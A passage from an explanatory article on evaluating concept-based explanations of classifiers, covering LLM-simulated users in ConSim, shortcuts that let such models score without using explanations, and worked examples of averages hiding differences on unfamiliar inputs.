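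- It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without any explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions. The experiments with GPT-4o-mini covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and other settings, and cost about $7. An experiment on that scale would hardly be possible with people.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds each representation by adding concepts and never subtracting them, ranked first, beating no explanation in 65% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, tied for second at 57%. Using the network's individual neurons as concepts gave 53%. Two older techniques that pack as much information as possible into a few directions, PCA and SVD, did worse than no explanation, at 47% and 44%. Two Gemini models produced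 similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. NMF works only with representations that contain no negative numbers, so the researchers had to modify some classifiers to include it.

The study also compared the ranking of methods with eleven other automatic measures. Of the four faithfulness measures, completeness had the weakest correlation, at 0.28, and the one that compares output probabilities had the strongest, at 0.46. Explanations with a larger share of active concepts did worse (−0.62). These are correlations between proxies, but they fit Colin and colleagues' view that a useful explanation has to balance faithfulness against complexity. For example, a list of every parameter in a model would be perfectly faithful but too complex to use.

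There is little evidence that simulated users behave like real ones. Poché and colleagues rely mainly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the match depended on the choice of model, whether it had a memory of earlier questions and how much its answers varied. The original study compared counterfactual and causal explanations, not concept-based ones. Poché and colleagues acknowledge in the ConSim paper that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order as simulated users.

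### When the simulated user already knows the answer

A language model may score well without using the explanation. Even in the original ConSim experiments, concepts made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when it could see the real class names. It could read "performed great heart surgeries", answer "surgeon", and agree with the classifier because both were usually right.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined this shortcut. It used test texts chosen so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, which means a simulated user that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models given only the task description and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. To do so, they must have matched at least 40%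 of its mistakes, since its correct answers could contribute at most 50 points. The same texts were apparently hard for both the language models and the classifier, so the models could match its mistakes without having learned anything about it.

The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The average score was 71.2% with both methods, though a person who knew little about the task would presumably find the first description much more useful.

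Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only gives each class's real name as its concept, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It scored higher than every real method because the simulated user could translate the labels and solve the task as before, although the explanation contained nothing about how the classifier works. The ranking of methods in ConSim may therefore partly reflect how clearly each method's concept words reveal the hidden class names.

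Three of the four language models in the follow-up gave the same answer about 85% of the time, but this agreement doesn't solve the problem, because one would expect it if they all solved the task directly. Telling the simulated user to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder for the language models. The follow-up used fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations differently, and their greater knowledge could also make it easier for them to solve the task directly.

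For unfamiliar inputs, a simulated user's prior knowledge can make an explanation seem more or less helpful than it would be to people. For example, a concept list for a sparrow might include "buff supercilium", a pale yellowish stripe above the eye. A language model trained on field guides can use this term immediately, but the lay people in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study probably could not, so the simulation would overstate the benefit. Three clear photographs of each species might teach those people a great deal but add nothing for a model that can already tell the species apart, so the simulation would understate the benefit.

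The problem is worse for inputs that are unfamiliar to both the classifier and the person, such as a scan of a rare retinal disease, because a language model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of the disease. The same concern applies to the vision-language model that judged concept names in Karmacharya and colleagues' tests.

A simulated user could also predict an OOD detector's flags without using the concept chart. Given a photograph of a horse with the label "collie", it could predict a flag from the mismatch alone. An experimenter would have to repeat the test without the chart to find out whether it helped. The ConSim experiments and the follow-up used texts from the classifiers' own tasks, so they provide no evidence about flagged inputs.

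### Why an average can favour the wrong explanation

Even a proxy that predicted average human accuracy perfectly could recommend the wrong explanation. Consider two invented explanations. With A, people make correct decisions on 85% of familiar inputs and 45% of unfamiliar ones. With B, the figures are 80% and 65%. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the averages are

A: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 45 = 81.0%

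B: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 65 = 78.5%

A scores 2.5 points higher overall, although B scores 20 points higher on the unfamiliar inputs. Their overall scores are equal when 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, and B scores higher when the share is larger.

Which explanation is better also depends on how much harm each mistake does. In 100 decisions, A leads to 4.5 fewer errors than B on familiar inputs and 2 more on unfamiliar ones. B is the better choice if an error on an unfamiliar input does more than 2.25 times as much harm as one on a familiar input, which is plausible in medicine.

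Looking only at flagged inputs helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and that people's accuracy with A or B depends only on whether the input is familiar. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, then 64% of flagged inputs are unfamiliar, and people are more accurate on flagged inputs with B (70.4%) than with A (59.4%). If only 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, about 86% of flagged inputs are familiar, and people are more accurate with A (79.4%) than with B (77.9%). A developer therefore needs separate results for familiar and unfamiliar flagged inputs, because a single figure for both would change with the share of unfamiliar inputs.

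Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind, though for example images and not for concepts. On natural dog photographs, with results weighted to reflect how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, people who saw the three most similar training images were right 82.9% of the time, better than any other group and better than the classifier alone (81.1%). The study's own mix of photographs was much harder. The classifier got a third of them right and a third wrong, and the remaining third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had made tiny changes to mislead the classifier. On this mix, people who saw the same kind of explanation were right 57.2% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw only the classifier's confidence (61.7%).

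Adversarial photographs are a special case of unfamiliar input because they look almost unchanged to a person, but an ordinary camera would be very unlikely to produce them. On the adversarial dogs, every kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label, often because the training images showed a breed that a lay person could hardly tell from the true one. On adversarial ImageNet pictures, which often show everyday objects, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about four points. When an input fools the model, the effect of an explanation may therefore depend on whether the person recognises what is in the picture, much as in Bogani and colleagues' studies of emails and sparrows.

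The way concepts are displayed can also affect how useful they are. ConSim described the same concepts in two ways, by their most activating words and by matching them to labels that a language model suggested. The word lists ranked first overall, while the suggested labels did worse than no explanation on half of the datasets. Any measure calculated from the concept vectors alone, such as completeness or separability, would give both versions the same score. For a chart of five bars, changing the names, the example patches or the profile could therefore change how much people benefit without changing the published scores.

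### What proxies can still do

Proxies are still useful. They take little time or money to compute, and another laboratory can recalculate them exactly, whereas a second group of participants may behave differently from the first. A developer choosing among dozens of weights for separability, for example, can't run an experiment with people for each one.

Automatic scores can also prevent a bad experiment. Rong and colleagues argue that every explanation should pass automatic tests of faithfulness before researchers show it to participants, and report that most studies don't check this thoroughly. Without these tests, participants may learn false rules about the model, or the study may measure only a placebo effect. The risk of a placebo effect is probably greatest in studies that ask for ratings. When Colin and colleagues showed participants maps that had nothing to do with the model, the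 participants' predictions did not improve noticeably in any scenario and were somewhat worse in two.

The argument supports using proxies to reject explanations that fail a minimum standard, such as doing better than random concepts, but not to limit human testing to the highest-scoring methods. In Colin and colleagues' husky and leaf scenarios, a developer who kept only the most faithful methods would have discarded some of the most useful ones.

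Testing with people may also cost less than developers assume. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method in one scenario with lay participants recruited online at about $50. Specialists would cost far more, so it would be sensible to discard failures automatically, then test several of the remaining explanations on lay people where the task allows it, and use specialists only for the few that help. To find out whether an automatic score is a good proxy for flagged inputs, researchers would also have to include explanations with a wide range of scores in those tests. If every explanation scores well, they can't tell whether low-scoring explanations help people less.
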